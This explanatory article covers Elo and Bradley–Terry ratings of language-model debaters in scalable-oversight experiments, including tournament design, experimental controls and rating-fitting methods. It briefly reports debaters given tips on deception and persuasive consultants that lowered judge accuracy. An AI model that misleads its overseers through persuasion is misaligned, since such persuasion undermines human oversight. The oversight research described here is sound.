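# Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings for the persuasiveness of language-model debaters

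## What a debater's rating is and why experiments use one

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Two language models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks one. The judge can be a person or another model, and usually has less information or ability than the debaters. The proposal assumes that telling the truth is easier than lying when an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

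Testing that assumption means comparing debaters of different skill, which requires a measure of skill. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) both use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each debater's rating is a single number fitted to the results of matches, so that the gap between two debaters' ratings predicts how often the judge will side with one against the other.

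### One question, two debaters

*L-Eval* (2023), a test of how well models handle long documents, includes the question "Why did Syme accept the mission with Tate?" It has four possible answers: Syme needed a way back to Earth, he felt he would collect a reward along the way, he respected Tate, or he had no plan for his life and jumped at the adventure. The correct answer is the reward, but nobody could know that without the story.

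To turn this into a debate, an experimenter keeps the correct answer and one wrong answer (say, the way back to Earth) and gives one to each of two models. A debater's assignment is the answer it has to defend. Both debaters can read the story. The judge sees only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write.

In Khan and colleagues' version, the debaters write for three rounds. They write simultaneously within each round and see the earlier rounds before starting the next. Each argument is limited to 150 words, so the judge reads at most 900 words instead of the story, which is typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Debaters may quote the story, and a simple program marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater with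 the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

The question about Syme comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. People who had read the whole passage wrote the questions. One group of annotators answered them with no time limit, and another had 45 seconds per question. The HARD subset, about half of the total, contains the questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong. From this subset, Khan and colleagues kept only questions about science-fiction stories, and only those that every untimed annotator answered correctly and called unambiguous.

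They also used the "best distractor" as the wrong answer, meaning the wrong option that annotators found most tempting. Kenton and colleagues, who ran debates on nine datasets, drew the wrong answer at random from the available options, which presumably leaves some debaters with a side that is hard to defend. If the wrong answer is weak, the debater with the right one wins however well either of them argues, so the choice of wrong answer affects any measure of skill.

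A naive judge, who answers the question without seeing a debate, provides a baseline for how much the debaters affect the judge's decision. On Khan and colleagues' questions, naive language models scored 48% and naive humans 60%, where guessing would give 50%. After reading debates between the strongest debaters, model judges reached 76% and human judges 88%. These judges have little to rely on except the arguments, so this is a good setting for measuring persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues found that debaters' ratings were closer together on tasks with no hidden article, where the judge can use its own knowledge.

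### What a raw win rate leaves out

The obvious measure is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. It has two problems.

One is the assignment. Take two debaters of exactly equal skill, and suppose the judge picks the correct answer in 70% of their debates. If one of them gets all the correct answers to defend, it wins 70% of the time and its equal wins 30%. Khan and colleagues deal with this by running every match twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaging the two win rates. In the example both debaters come back to 50%. The averaged figure is the one that goes into a debater's aggregate rating. (Researchers also fit separate ratings for the correct and the incorrect side, which requires knowing which is which.)

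When a debater faces a copy of itself, its averaged win rate is always 50%, which makes it meaningless. Researchers call these matches self-play and use them to measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. The 76% above is a judge accuracy. Evidence about which debater is more persuasive comes from cross-play, in which different debaters face each other.

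The other problem is that a debater's win rate depends on its opponent. Khan and colleagues made debaters of many strengths out of a few models, mostly by best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N candidate arguments and a preference model selects the one it scores as most persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16 won 77.4% of its debates against its own best-of-1 version and 27.5% against a strengthened Claude 2.1. The debater, judge and question set were the same in both cases, so neither figure is more correct than the other as its win rate.

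Averaging a debater's win rates over its matches doesn't help much, because debaters meet different opponents. GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-4 played four matches, three of them against other versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and averaged a 49.7% win rate. A Claude 2.1 debater that revised its arguments after criticism also played four, all against Claude models, and averaged 47.0%. Yet in the final ranking of 20 debaters under the same judge, the Claude debater came 13th and GPT-3.5-Turbo 18th. The averages would be comparable if every debater had played every other, but that would have taken 190 matches, and the tournament had 40.

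### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

A rating gets round this by assuming that each debater has one underlying strength, and that the chance of winning a match depends only on the difference between the two strengths. The standard way to write this down is the Bradley–Terry model. In the form given by Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, the probability that player i beats player j is

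P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

where s_i and s_j are the two players' scores. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s_i) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), and from there the odds of i winning are e^(s_i − s_j). Take the logarithm and what remains is s_i − s_j. So the log-odds of a win are just the difference between the scores, and a beginner could use the model with nothing more than subtraction and a table.

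The Elo formula, which is the one Khan and colleagues print, looks different:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Elo and Bradley–Terry are the same model on different scales. Elo uses base 10 instead of e and a scale factor of 400. Since 10 equals e^2.303, an Elo rating is a Bradley–Terry score multiplied by 400/2.303, or about 174. A debater that leads by 1 in Bradley–Terry units therefore leads by about 174 Elo points, and its predicted win rate is 73% on either scale.

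| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The scale is far from linear in win rate. The first 100 points of lead add 14 percentage points to the win rate, while going from 200 to 400 adds only 15. When the lead is large, a small change in win rate therefore corresponds to a big change in rating.

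The same formula converts a win rate w against an opponent into a rating lead of 400 × log10(w / (1 − w)). GPT-3.5-Turbo won 77.4% against its best-of-1 version, a lead of 214 points, and 27.5% against the strengthened Claude 2.1, a deficit of 168. If these leads add, the Claude debater is 382 points above the best-of-1 GPT-3.5-Turbo and should beat it about 90% of the time. Those two never met in the tournament, but another Claude 2.1 debater, ranked somewhat lower, won 86.5% against the best-of-1 GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the prediction is at least plausible.

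That little calculation is most of the appeal of ratings: 40 matches yield a forecast for all 190 pairs. It also exposes the assumption that carries the weight, which statisticians call additivity: the lead of A over C has to be the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. Nothing guarantees this. A debater might be good at beating one particular style of opponent, and then no single number per debater will reproduce the results. (The ratings in the published studies come from fitting all the matches together, so they won't equal leads worked out from one match at a time.)

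### Only differences mean anything

Both formulas use only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every debater's rating would not change any predicted win rate. The zero point therefore can't be determined from match results and has to be chosen. Newman scales the strengths e^s so that their geometric mean is 1, which makes each strength the odds of beating an average player. Khan and colleagues instead set the rating of a reference debater, Claude 2.1 with a single sampled argument, to zero.

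On that scale, across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 has a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 at best-of-4 has 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16 has −60. A rating of 141 corresponds to an expected win rate of about 69% against the reference debater. The 201-point gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo corresponds to an expected win rate of about 76% for GPT-4-Turbo when the two debate each other.

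Chess ratings are no guide to what counts as a good rating for a debater. The United States Chess Federation originally aimed for an average club player to have 1500 points, but nobody set a similar target for debaters, so a rating of 141 doesn't mean a debater is terrible. Two debaters with 141 points in different studies, with different opponents and judges, may differ greatly in skill.

### Where the ratings came from

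The mathematician Ernst Zermelo described the model in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, using chess as his example. He called the parameters *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths, and gave a method for computing them from a table of wins and losses. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry later arrived at the same model, which Newman calls a rediscovery. They published it in 1952 as a tool for paired comparisons, in which a subject looks at two things at a time and names the preferred one, much as a debate judge does.

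Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, developed his rating system for practical use. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 to replace an older system that had produced some odd ratings, and the World Chess Federation followed in 1970. Elo originally assumed that a player's performance on a given day follows a normal distribution. The formula above uses the logistic curve, which is easier to work with and gives nearly the same predictions for most purposes.

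Debate researchers use the Elo scale from chess but little of the rest of the chess system. Chess ratings change after each game or event because players improve and decline, and the update has to be simple enough to do by hand. A language model with fixed settings does not improve or decline, and all its win rates are available at the end of the tournament, so a computer can fit every rating at once.

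### Measuring skill without an answer key

Debate is ultimately meant to help judges reach correct answers, but measuring their accuracy requires an answer key. This is the main reason experimenters rate debaters. Careful readers can supply an answer key for a short story, but debate is meant for cases where they can't, because the systems under supervision have gone beyond what human experts can check. Khan and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that depends only on the judge's choices. To compute a win rate averaged over both assignments, an experimenter needs to know which answer the judge picked and who defended it, but not which answer was true.

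A second reason to use a rating applies even where an answer key exists. Language models trained to be honest tend to give up when they have to defend something false. Khan and colleagues found that debaters conceded outright, even when explicitly told not to. Each concession points the judge to the correct answer, so judge accuracy goes up as the debating gets worse. If a model gave up whenever it was assigned the wrong side, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the result would be worthless to anyone who didn't already know which side was wrong.

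A rating penalises a debater that gives up when it is assigned the wrong answer. Suppose such a model faces an opponent that argues hard for whichever answer it is assigned. If the model wins 70% of the debates in which it has the correct answer and none of the others, its win rate averaged over the two sides is 35%, which puts its rating 108 points below the opponent's. Khan and colleagues saw a milder form of this behaviour when they gave the debater on the wrong side its own prompt with tips on deception. Judge accuracy improved, but usually because the debater had admitted that it was defending the incorrect answer. They went back to identical prompts for both sides and chose among prompts by rating.

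A measure built on the judge's approval may reward whatever the judge happens to like. Khan and colleagues found an example of this problem in consultancy, their comparison method, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. As they made the consultants more persuasive, judge accuracy fell. Higher persuasiveness is good only if something in the set-up, such as an opponent with access to the same story, makes the truth easier to argue for.

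Computing a debater's rating doesn't require an answer key, but experiments use datasets that have one, such as QuALITY, so that researchers can check whether higher-rated debaters also lead the judge to the correct answer more often. Khan and colleagues found a strong correlation on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of task and found that stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only slightly. On questions without a hidden article, they saw little difference between debaters in either rating or accuracy. Given these results, it would be rash to assume that a higher rating means a more accurate judge on a new task where nobody can check the answers.

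## Choosing the debaters and pairing them in a tournament

Most debate tournaments are meant to test whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. An experimenter therefore needs debaters that cover a wide range of skill, preferably in small steps, and a way to rate them all on one scale without running every possible match.

### Making debaters of different strengths

Using different base models gives a wide range of skill with little work. Kenton and colleagues used Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and got a fifth debater by adding best-of-4 sampling to Gemini 1.5 Pro. But some models also concede more readily, exceed the word limit or misquote the text, and a rating combines these differences with how well they argue. Four models also give only four points on a graph of accuracy against skill.

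Best-of-N produces more debaters to rate from the same models. Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters out of four models: seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and one of Claude 1.3. At best-of-16, the preference model (GPT-4-Turbo, which can't see the story either) reads each of the 16 candidate arguments opposite a placeholder for the opponent's argument, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong," and must reply A or B. The candidate that gets the highest log-probability for the debater's own letter goes into the debate.

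The placeholder stands in for the opponent's argument, which doesn't exist yet because both debaters write at the same time. It is very easy to beat. In one example that Khan and colleagues print, two candidate arguments scored log-probabilities of −0.00015 and −0.048, or 99.98% and 95.3%, so the choice between them depended on how close to certainty the preference model got. Kenton and colleagues thought it more principled to compare the candidates with each other. They also had no access to log-probabilities, so they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the most persuasive of its own four arguments. "Best-of-4" therefore refers to different procedures in the two studies.

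Other settings can also change as N grows. Khan and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.4 for single arguments to 0.8 for N up to 16 and 1.0 for best-of-32, to get more varied candidates. They suspect that the higher temperature is why GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing from going beyond 16.

Critique-and-refinement is a more elaborate way to strengthen a debater:

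1. The debater writes one or more arguments, and the preference model selects the most persuasive.
2. A critic model that can read the story writes several critiques of it, each at most 150 words long.
3. Another preference model rates how helpful each critique is, and the debater receives the best one.
4. The debater rewrites its argument. If best-of-N is also in use, it writes N new versions and the preference model selects again.

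Best-of-4 with eight critiques takes 16 calls (four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites), as many as best-of-16, but Khan and colleagues found it less effective. Debaters also conceded more often, because a critic that has read the story may ask the debater on the wrong side for evidence that doesn't exist. Khan and colleagues had to tell the critic to help the debater defend its assigned answer even when that answer was wrong. When Claude 2.1 refused to revise an argument on ethical grounds, they kept the original.

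Adding example debates to the prompt and fine-tuning on debates between humans both did little to raise ratings. Eight examples raised Claude 2.1's rating slightly, but 32 lowered it. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo was rated between the ordinary GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.0.

Training a debater goes further than best-of-N, which is only a stand-in for it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, first trained Llama 3 8B on transcripts of earlier debates. They then had it debate itself, writing two versions of each speech, and trained it towards the version that left the judge more confident in its side. Their debaters are checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in this training. Checkpoints suit the question well because Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models. Using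 checkpoints also keeps the base model fixed, but the style of arguing still changes. The fully trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as the initial one.

### Round-robin: playing every pair

In a round-robin tournament every debater meets every other, so n debaters need n(n − 1)/2 matches. That is six matches for four debaters and 190 for twenty.

Arnesen and colleagues ran a round-robin between their checkpoints on 433 questions and fitted Elo ratings to the results. They reported each rating as the win rate it implies against an average debater, which was 31% for the initial checkpoint and 67% for the fully trained one. These win rates correspond to Elo ratings 139 points below average and 123 points above. The 262-point gap implies that the trained model should beat the initial one 82% of the time, and they report 82.5% for that pairing. A round-robin allows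 this comparison for every pair because every pair has met.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) paired o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in a round-robin. Their 145 questions were moral dilemmas and contested opinions with no answer key. Each of the six pairs debated every question twice, swapping stances, for 12 debates per question. The judge evaluated each debate twice, making 24 decisions per question and 3,480 in all. This was manageable because there were only four debaters and each wrote one argument per turn.

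In Khan and colleagues' tournament, one match covers 291 questions in both assignments, which makes 582 debates with six arguments each. They also generated three candidates for every one they needed, because they discarded those of the wrong length. A single match between two best-of-16 debaters therefore takes about 168,000 generated arguments. They could not reuse a debater's arguments against a new opponent, because from the second round on each argument replies to what the opponent wrote, so the amount of generation depends mainly on the number of matches.

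### The Swiss tournament, round by round

A Swiss tournament reduces the number of matches by pairing debaters of similar strength. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of debaters, rounded up, so 20 debaters need five rounds. Each debater plays one match per round, which makes ten matches a round.

The procedure starts from a seed list, a first guess at the ranking. Khan and colleagues based theirs on small round-robins between Claude and GPT models, and wrongly assumed that every GPT-4-Turbo debater would beat every Claude debater. In each round, the program sorts the debaters by points and pairs each with the nearest one it hasn't played yet. The two debate all 291 questions in both assignments, and whichever has the higher average win rate gets one point.

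In the first round, neighbours on the seed list played each other. In the published match results, GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 (seed 2) beat GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-32 (seed 1) with 50.5%, which earned the same point as a win by a larger margin would have. In the second round, debaters played opponents with the same first-round result.

By the third round, five debaters had two points each. Four of them played each other, and the fifth, GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-8, had to play the highest seed among the debaters with one point. That was GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-32, which had lost its opening match with 49.5% of the debates. The GPT-3.5-Turbo debater had earned its points against other versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and it won 18.1% of the debates in this match. Lower in the standings, GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-2 was also left over, and it won 17.1% of the debates against a GPT-4-Turbo debater that had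 lost twice.

In the fourth round, GPT-4-Turbo with a single sampled argument would have faced Claude 2.1 at best-of-4 with eight critiques. The two had already met, so under the no-rematch rule GPT-4-Turbo played the single-argument Claude 2.1 instead. Khan and colleagues stopped after that round because they judged that the ratings were already representative and that a fifth round would be a poor use of their API credits.

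Points only decide who plays whom. The ratings come from the win rates, so a narrow win counts for less than a rout. But the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, did influence the pairings. Khan and colleagues later had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts. GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed two of the ten first-round results, including the one between the top two seeds, so using it as the tournament judge would have changed the matches from the second round on.

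### What near-neighbour pairing costs

Close matches are statistically preferable because a given number of debates measures the gap between two similar debaters more precisely than the gap between a strong one and a weak one. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, while near 90% it corresponds to about 19.

The drawback is that distant debaters rarely meet. This table groups the 40 matches by base model, counting Claude 1.3 with the Claude debaters, and shows how many of the possible pairs were played.

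| | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 10 of 21 | 6 of 56 | 2 of 35 |
| Claude | | 10 of 28 | 6 of 40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | | | 6 of 10 |

In 26 of the 40 matches, both debaters came from the same family. Only two matches paired GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they happened only because a points group had an odd number of members.

All other comparisons between the top and the bottom of the ranking are indirect. For example, GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with a single argument never debated each other, and the shortest connection between them is a chain of four matches. There are several such chains. Each gives an estimate of the rating gap if we convert its win rates into leads and add them up, but the total differs between chains. The chain through GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-2 and two GPT-4-Turbo debaters gives a gap of 386 points, while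 another through three Claude 2.1 debaters gives 451.

Fitting all the matches at once strikes a compromise between such chains, which is better than relying on any one of them. Still, sampling error builds up with each link, and the sum is meaningful only if the leads really do add. Leads of 386 and 451 points correspond to win rates of 90% and 93%, so the ranking is the same either way. But a line fitted to judge accuracy against rating depends on the distance between the highest and lowest ratings, which the tournament measures less directly than anything else.

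A few extra matches between the top and the bottom would help. Each would be less informative about the exact gap, but they would show whether the long chains of matches linking the two ends had given a wrong estimate. Five of them would have added an eighth to the number of matches in this tournament. Bad seeding is a related risk, because with only four rounds a debater that starts in the wrong place has little time to reach opponents of its own strength. Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters could be ranked fairly clearly by base model, so their seeds were probably good enough. A set of unfamiliar models would need more pilot matches or more rounds.

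### Random pairing of opening arguments

Kenton and colleagues avoided writing new arguments for each pairing in another way, by limiting debates to opening arguments. Each side writes its opening without seeing the other's, so the same opening can be reused against any opponent. If five debaters each write one argument for each answer, they produce ten arguments per question, which can be combined into 20 cross-play debates that each require only a new judgment.

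They then sampled 512 pairings at random, with an equal share from each dataset, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge them. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle images, which leaves eight text datasets and presumably 64 pairings from each. For the separate ratings, they treated each debater as two players, one with the correct answer and one with the incorrect answer, so they estimated ten ratings from the same 512 results.

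With five debaters and 512 random draws, every pair meets many times, so strong and weak debaters face each other directly. But each pair has far fewer debates than in Khan and colleagues' tournament, which gave each match 582. An even spread would give each of the ten pairs about 51 debates, and only about 19 on the three datasets with a hidden article, which Kenton and colleagues rated separately. These smaller samples may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results.

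Opening arguments also leave out rebuttal, which is supposed to be the point of debate. A model good at exposing misleading quotations gets no credit for it. Several experiments suggest that the loss is small with current judges. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change in judge accuracy when they cut debates from three turns to one, and Arnesen and colleagues found one-turn debates as accurate as two-turn debates. But a debater's rating could change with the number of turns even if accuracy didn't.

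### Keeping everything else equal

A debater can also win because it had an easier answer to defend, a better position on the page, more words or a prompt that suited it. Each of these factors needs its own control, and so does the choice of questions.

**Swapping the assignments.** Running each match twice, with the debaters switching answers, offsets the advantage of defending the easier answer. Random pairing evens out the assignments only on average. The two debates can be scored in different ways. Suppose a debater gets 90% of the judge's confidence when it defends the correct answer and 20% when it defends the incorrect one. Khan and colleagues count votes, so the match is a draw, with one win each. Arnesen and colleagues average the confidences, so the debater wins with 55%. Averaging finds a winner even on questions where the correct side always wins, but it requires meaningful confidences,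 which is partly why they fine-tuned their judge.

Language-model judges often favour the answer in a particular position, so it helps to have them judge each debate in both orders. Khan and colleagues had the judge read every transcript twice, with answers A and B swapped. They didn't need to rerun the debates because they had kept names and letters out of the debaters' prompts, so labels like "Debater B" and "answer A" never appeared in the arguments.

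Skipping this control distorts some ratings more than others. Suppose two equally good debaters each argue both sides of questions on which the truth confers no advantage, and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If the correct answer always comes first, each debater has the favoured position once per question, so their aggregate ratings are correctly equal. But the correct side wins 60% of the debates, so separate ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect answers would show a 70-point Elo advantage for the correct answer, due entirely to position bias. This problem is realistic, since Khan and colleagues told Kenton and colleagues that the single-order setting in their own experiments always listed the correct answer first.

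Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order was enough, since using both orders left mean accuracy the same and reduced the variance only slightly. Randomising is the minimum, but when a debate may have taken hundreds of calls to write, judging it in both orders seems worth the one extra judge call.

Swapping is impossible if the debaters speak in turn, because the second speaker's arguments reply to the first's. Carro and colleagues ran both formats and found that speaking in turn strongly favoured the second speaker. They alternated which model opened, which evens out that advantage, but another problem remained. In this format the opening model chose its stance and its opponent had to take the other. When two models preferred opposite stances, both of their debates had the same assignment, and nothing cancelled the advantage of an easier stance. Simultaneous debate is the safer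 choice for ratings. (Kenton and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two formats, but they were comparing judge accuracy, where a bonus for the second speaker largely cancels out if the correct answer goes second half the time.)

A tournament should cap the length of arguments, because model judges tend to favour longer ones. In Khan and colleagues' early experiments, critique-and-refinement beat the baseline but also made the arguments much longer, so the team couldn't tell whether the refinement or the extra length was winning the debates. They eventually asked for 100 words and rejected arguments under 70 or over 150. If too few candidates passed, they filled the pool with rejected ones, truncating those that were too long.

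Stating a word limit in the prompt is not enough, since Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both gave their debaters a word limit in the prompt, and neither describes rejecting arguments that broke it. Even under the strict filter, one argument can be more than twice as long as another (150 words against 70), and debaters using critique-and-refinement still wrote longer arguments than the others. It would be sensible to report average word counts next to the ratings.

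Both debaters should get the same prompt. Telling one debater that its answer is wrong encourages it to give up, as the previous section described. Different prompts may also produce small differences in style that reveal to the judge which side is wrong. And in the situation debate is meant for, nobody knows which debater should get which prompt.

Using the same prompt for every model does not ensure a fair comparison. Khan and colleagues first tuned their prompts on Claude 2 and found that some of the improvements did not carry over to GPT-4-Turbo. Repeating the assigned answer back to Claude 2.1 before it argued made it concede less and raised its rating, while GPT-4-Turbo benefited most from space to think in private. They eventually tuned on both model families at once. A model the prompt wasn't tuned for may get a lower rating than it deserves, and this probably applies to most models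 added late to a tournament.

**Ratings and judge accuracy are best measured on separate questions.** Khan and colleagues used 291 questions for cross-play and another 400 for the self-play debates that measure judge accuracy, with at most five questions from any one story. If both measurements used the same questions, a model that happened to find decisive quotations for those stories would get a higher rating and its judges would also be more accurate, so the two would appear related even if skill had no general effect on accuracy. Separate questions also limit the harm from prompt tuning, because Khan and colleagues chose prompts by rating on 291 QuALITY questions, apparently the same ones as in the final tournament.

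Trained debaters may also have already seen some of the test questions. Arnesen and colleagues removed every test question that appeared in the training transcripts or shared a story with one that did, which left 433. They seem to have used those 433 both for the round-robin and for measuring judge accuracy, so the two measurements still overlapped.

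## Turning win rates into ratings

The rating gaps implied by different pairings rarely add up exactly, so the final ratings have to be a compromise. Researchers compute them by maximum likelihood, by least squares, or by adjusting the ratings after every result, as chess federations do. Maximum likelihood and least squares usually give almost the same ratings, but ratings adjusted after every result depend on the order of the debates.

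In Khan and colleagues' tournament, three versions of Claude 2.1 all debated each other: best-of-16, best-of-4, and a "critique debater" that revises each argument after receiving the better of two critiques. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, best-of-16 won 55.6% of its debates against best-of-4, best-of-4 won 58.7% against the critique debater, and best-of-16 won 63.1% against the critique debater. Converted separately, these win rates give leads of 39, 61 and 93 Elo points. Best-of-16 is therefore 93 points above the critique debater based on their own match, but 100 points above it if we add the leads from the two matches involving best-of-4.

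### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood picks the ratings that would have made the observed results most probable. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, writes the logarithm of that probability as

ℓ = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij × [ln γ_i − ln(γ_i + γ_j)]

where w_ij is the number of times debater i beat debater j, and γ_i is the strength of debater i, which is e^(s_i) in the earlier notation. Each win adds the log of the probability that the model gave to that win. The formula treats all debates as independent. That isn't quite true when the same 291 questions come up in every match, but the problem affects the confidence intervals more than the ratings themselves.

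At the maximum, a tiny change to any one rating leaves ℓ unchanged. Taking the derivative with respect to s_i and setting it to zero gives

W_i = Σ_j N_ij × γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

Here W_i is the total number of debates i won, and N_ij is the number of debates between i and j. The right-hand side is the number of wins the ratings predict for i, so in the best fit, every debater's expected wins equal its actual wins. Predictions for single matches can still be off, as long as the errors cancel out over all of a debater's matches.

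Solving for the γ_i outside the sum turns the condition into a recipe:

1. Give every debater a strength of 1.
2. For each debater, add up N_ij / (γ_i + γ_j) over its opponents, and divide its total wins by that sum. The result is its new strength.
3. Repeat with the new strengths until they stop changing.
4. Convert each strength to Elo points with 400 × log10(γ_i), and subtract the reference debater's figure from all of them.

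The three matches in the example were equally large, so we can treat each pair as having debated 100 times. Best-of-16 then has 55.6 + 63.1 = 118.7 wins, best-of-4 has 103.1 and the critique debater has 78.2. In the first pass, best-of-16 gets a strength of 118.7 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.187, and the other two get 1.031 and 0.782. With the critique debater's rating set to zero, best-of-16 gets 72 points and best-of-4 gets 48. The second pass gives 90 and 58, the third gives 94 and 59, and after a few more the ratings settle at 96 and 59.

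| Match | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate | Lead from this match alone | Fitted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 v best-of-4 | 55.6% | 55.3% | 39 | 37 |
| Best-of-4 v critique debater | 58.7% | 58.4% | 61 | 59 |
| Best-of-16 v critique debater | 63.1% | 63.4% | 93 | 96 |

The fitted lead of best-of-16 over the critique debater falls between the direct figure of 93 and the indirect figure of 100. It is closer to 93 because the indirect figure contains the sampling error of two matches instead of one. Each fitted win rate misses the observed one by 0.3 percentage points, or about two debates in 582. That is a good fit, but two ratings have to reproduce only three win rates here. Larger sets of triangles, covered later, test additivity more seriously. Fitting all 40 matches instead of these three would shift the ratings, because each of these debaters also played others.

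This is the method from Zermelo's 1929 paper, and Hunter showed that it is a minorization–maximization (MM) algorithm. Each pass replaces ℓ with a simpler function that equals ℓ at the current strengths and lies below it everywhere else, then moves to the simpler function's maximum, so ℓ never decreases from one pass to the next. Since ℓ has only one peak, the method reaches the same ratings from any starting point, provided a finite answer exists. Newman gives a variant that needs fewer passes, but with 20 debaters any version finishes almost instantly.

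Standard logistic regression software can also do the fit. Each debate becomes a row with +1 in one debater's column and −1 in its opponent's. If the regression has no intercept, its coefficients are the Bradley–Terry scores. This is probably the least error-prone method for someone who doesn't want to write their own code.

### Least squares on the win rates

Khan and colleagues did not use maximum likelihood. They chose the ratings that minimise the squared error between predicted and observed win rates:

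Cost = Σ (predicted win rate − observed win rate)²

The sum runs over the pairs that met, and the predictions come from the Elo formula. Every rating started at zero, and the reference debater's stayed there while BFGS, a standard optimiser, adjusted the others to minimise the sum. BFGS estimates how the sum changes with each rating, moves the ratings together to reduce it, and uses the slopes from earlier steps to set how far they move.

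On the three-debater example, least squares also gives 59 and 96. The two methods differ by less than a tenth of a point, far too little to detect with 582 debates.

Least squares is easy to explain and needs only the published win rates. Its squared error can in principle have more than one local minimum, a problem maximum likelihood doesn't have, because the predicted win-rate curve flattens at both ends. It's therefore worth running the optimiser from a few starting points to check that it always reaches the same solution.

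### Updating after every debate

The original Elo system keeps a running rating for each player. After each game, it changes player 1's rating by

K × (S − P)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the win probability that the Elo formula predicted, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. An expected win earns few points and an upset earns many.

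Elo ratings depend on the order of the debates. Suppose two debaters start with equal ratings, K is 32, and they debate each other twice, winning once each. The winner of the first debate gains 16 points and its opponent loses 16. The first winner is now the favourite, so its rating drops 17.5 points when it loses the second debate. It finishes about 3 points behind its opponent, even though each has one win and one loss.

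With many debates, order can matter far more. *Chatbot Arena*, a public site where people vote on the answers of two anonymous chatbots, once computed its ratings this way, and the code reprinted in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) sets K to 4. Claude 2.1 at best-of-16 won about 324 of its 582 debates against Claude 2.1 at best-of-4. With K at 4, if the program processed all those wins first, best-of-16 would build a lead of about 450 points, then lose 258 debates in a row and end about 350 points behind. If it processed the losses first, best-of-16 would end about 400 points ahead. Its 55.6% win rate corresponds to a lead of 39 points.

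A results file might easily list all 291 debates with one assignment of sides before the 291 with the other. With K at 4, the last couple of hundred debates mostly determine the result, so the final ratings would mainly reflect how each debater did on one side of the question. Even if the file is in random order, the final lead will typically be off by about 20 points, half the lead being measured. A smaller K reduces this scatter but makes the ratings slower to leave their starting values.

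### When the methods disagree

Least squares and maximum likelihood gave similar ratings for the Claude debaters because the win rates were close to 50%, nearly additive and based on matches of equal size. The two methods' ratings diverge when those conditions fail.

Suppose A wins 75% against B, B wins 75% against C, and A wins 80% against C. The first two results together imply that A is 382 points above C, while the direct match implies 241. If all three matches have the same number of debates, maximum likelihood puts A 298 points above C and least squares puts it 318 above. If the match between A and C has ten times as many debates as each of the others, the maximum likelihood estimate falls to 249, close to the 241 from the direct match. Least squares, with the cost function that Khan and colleagues print, stays at 318 because that function has no term for the number of debates.

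In the equal-sized case, the methods differ because they treat lopsided results differently. With 582 independent debates, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.1 percentage points at 50% and 1.2 at 90%, so a three-point miss is much stronger evidence against the ratings in a lopsided match than in a close one. Least squares penalises both misses equally, while maximum likelihood penalises the lopsided one more. Weighted least squares, which multiplies each squared error by the number of debates and divides it by p(1 − p), where p is the fitted win rate, gives practically the same answer as maximum likelihood.

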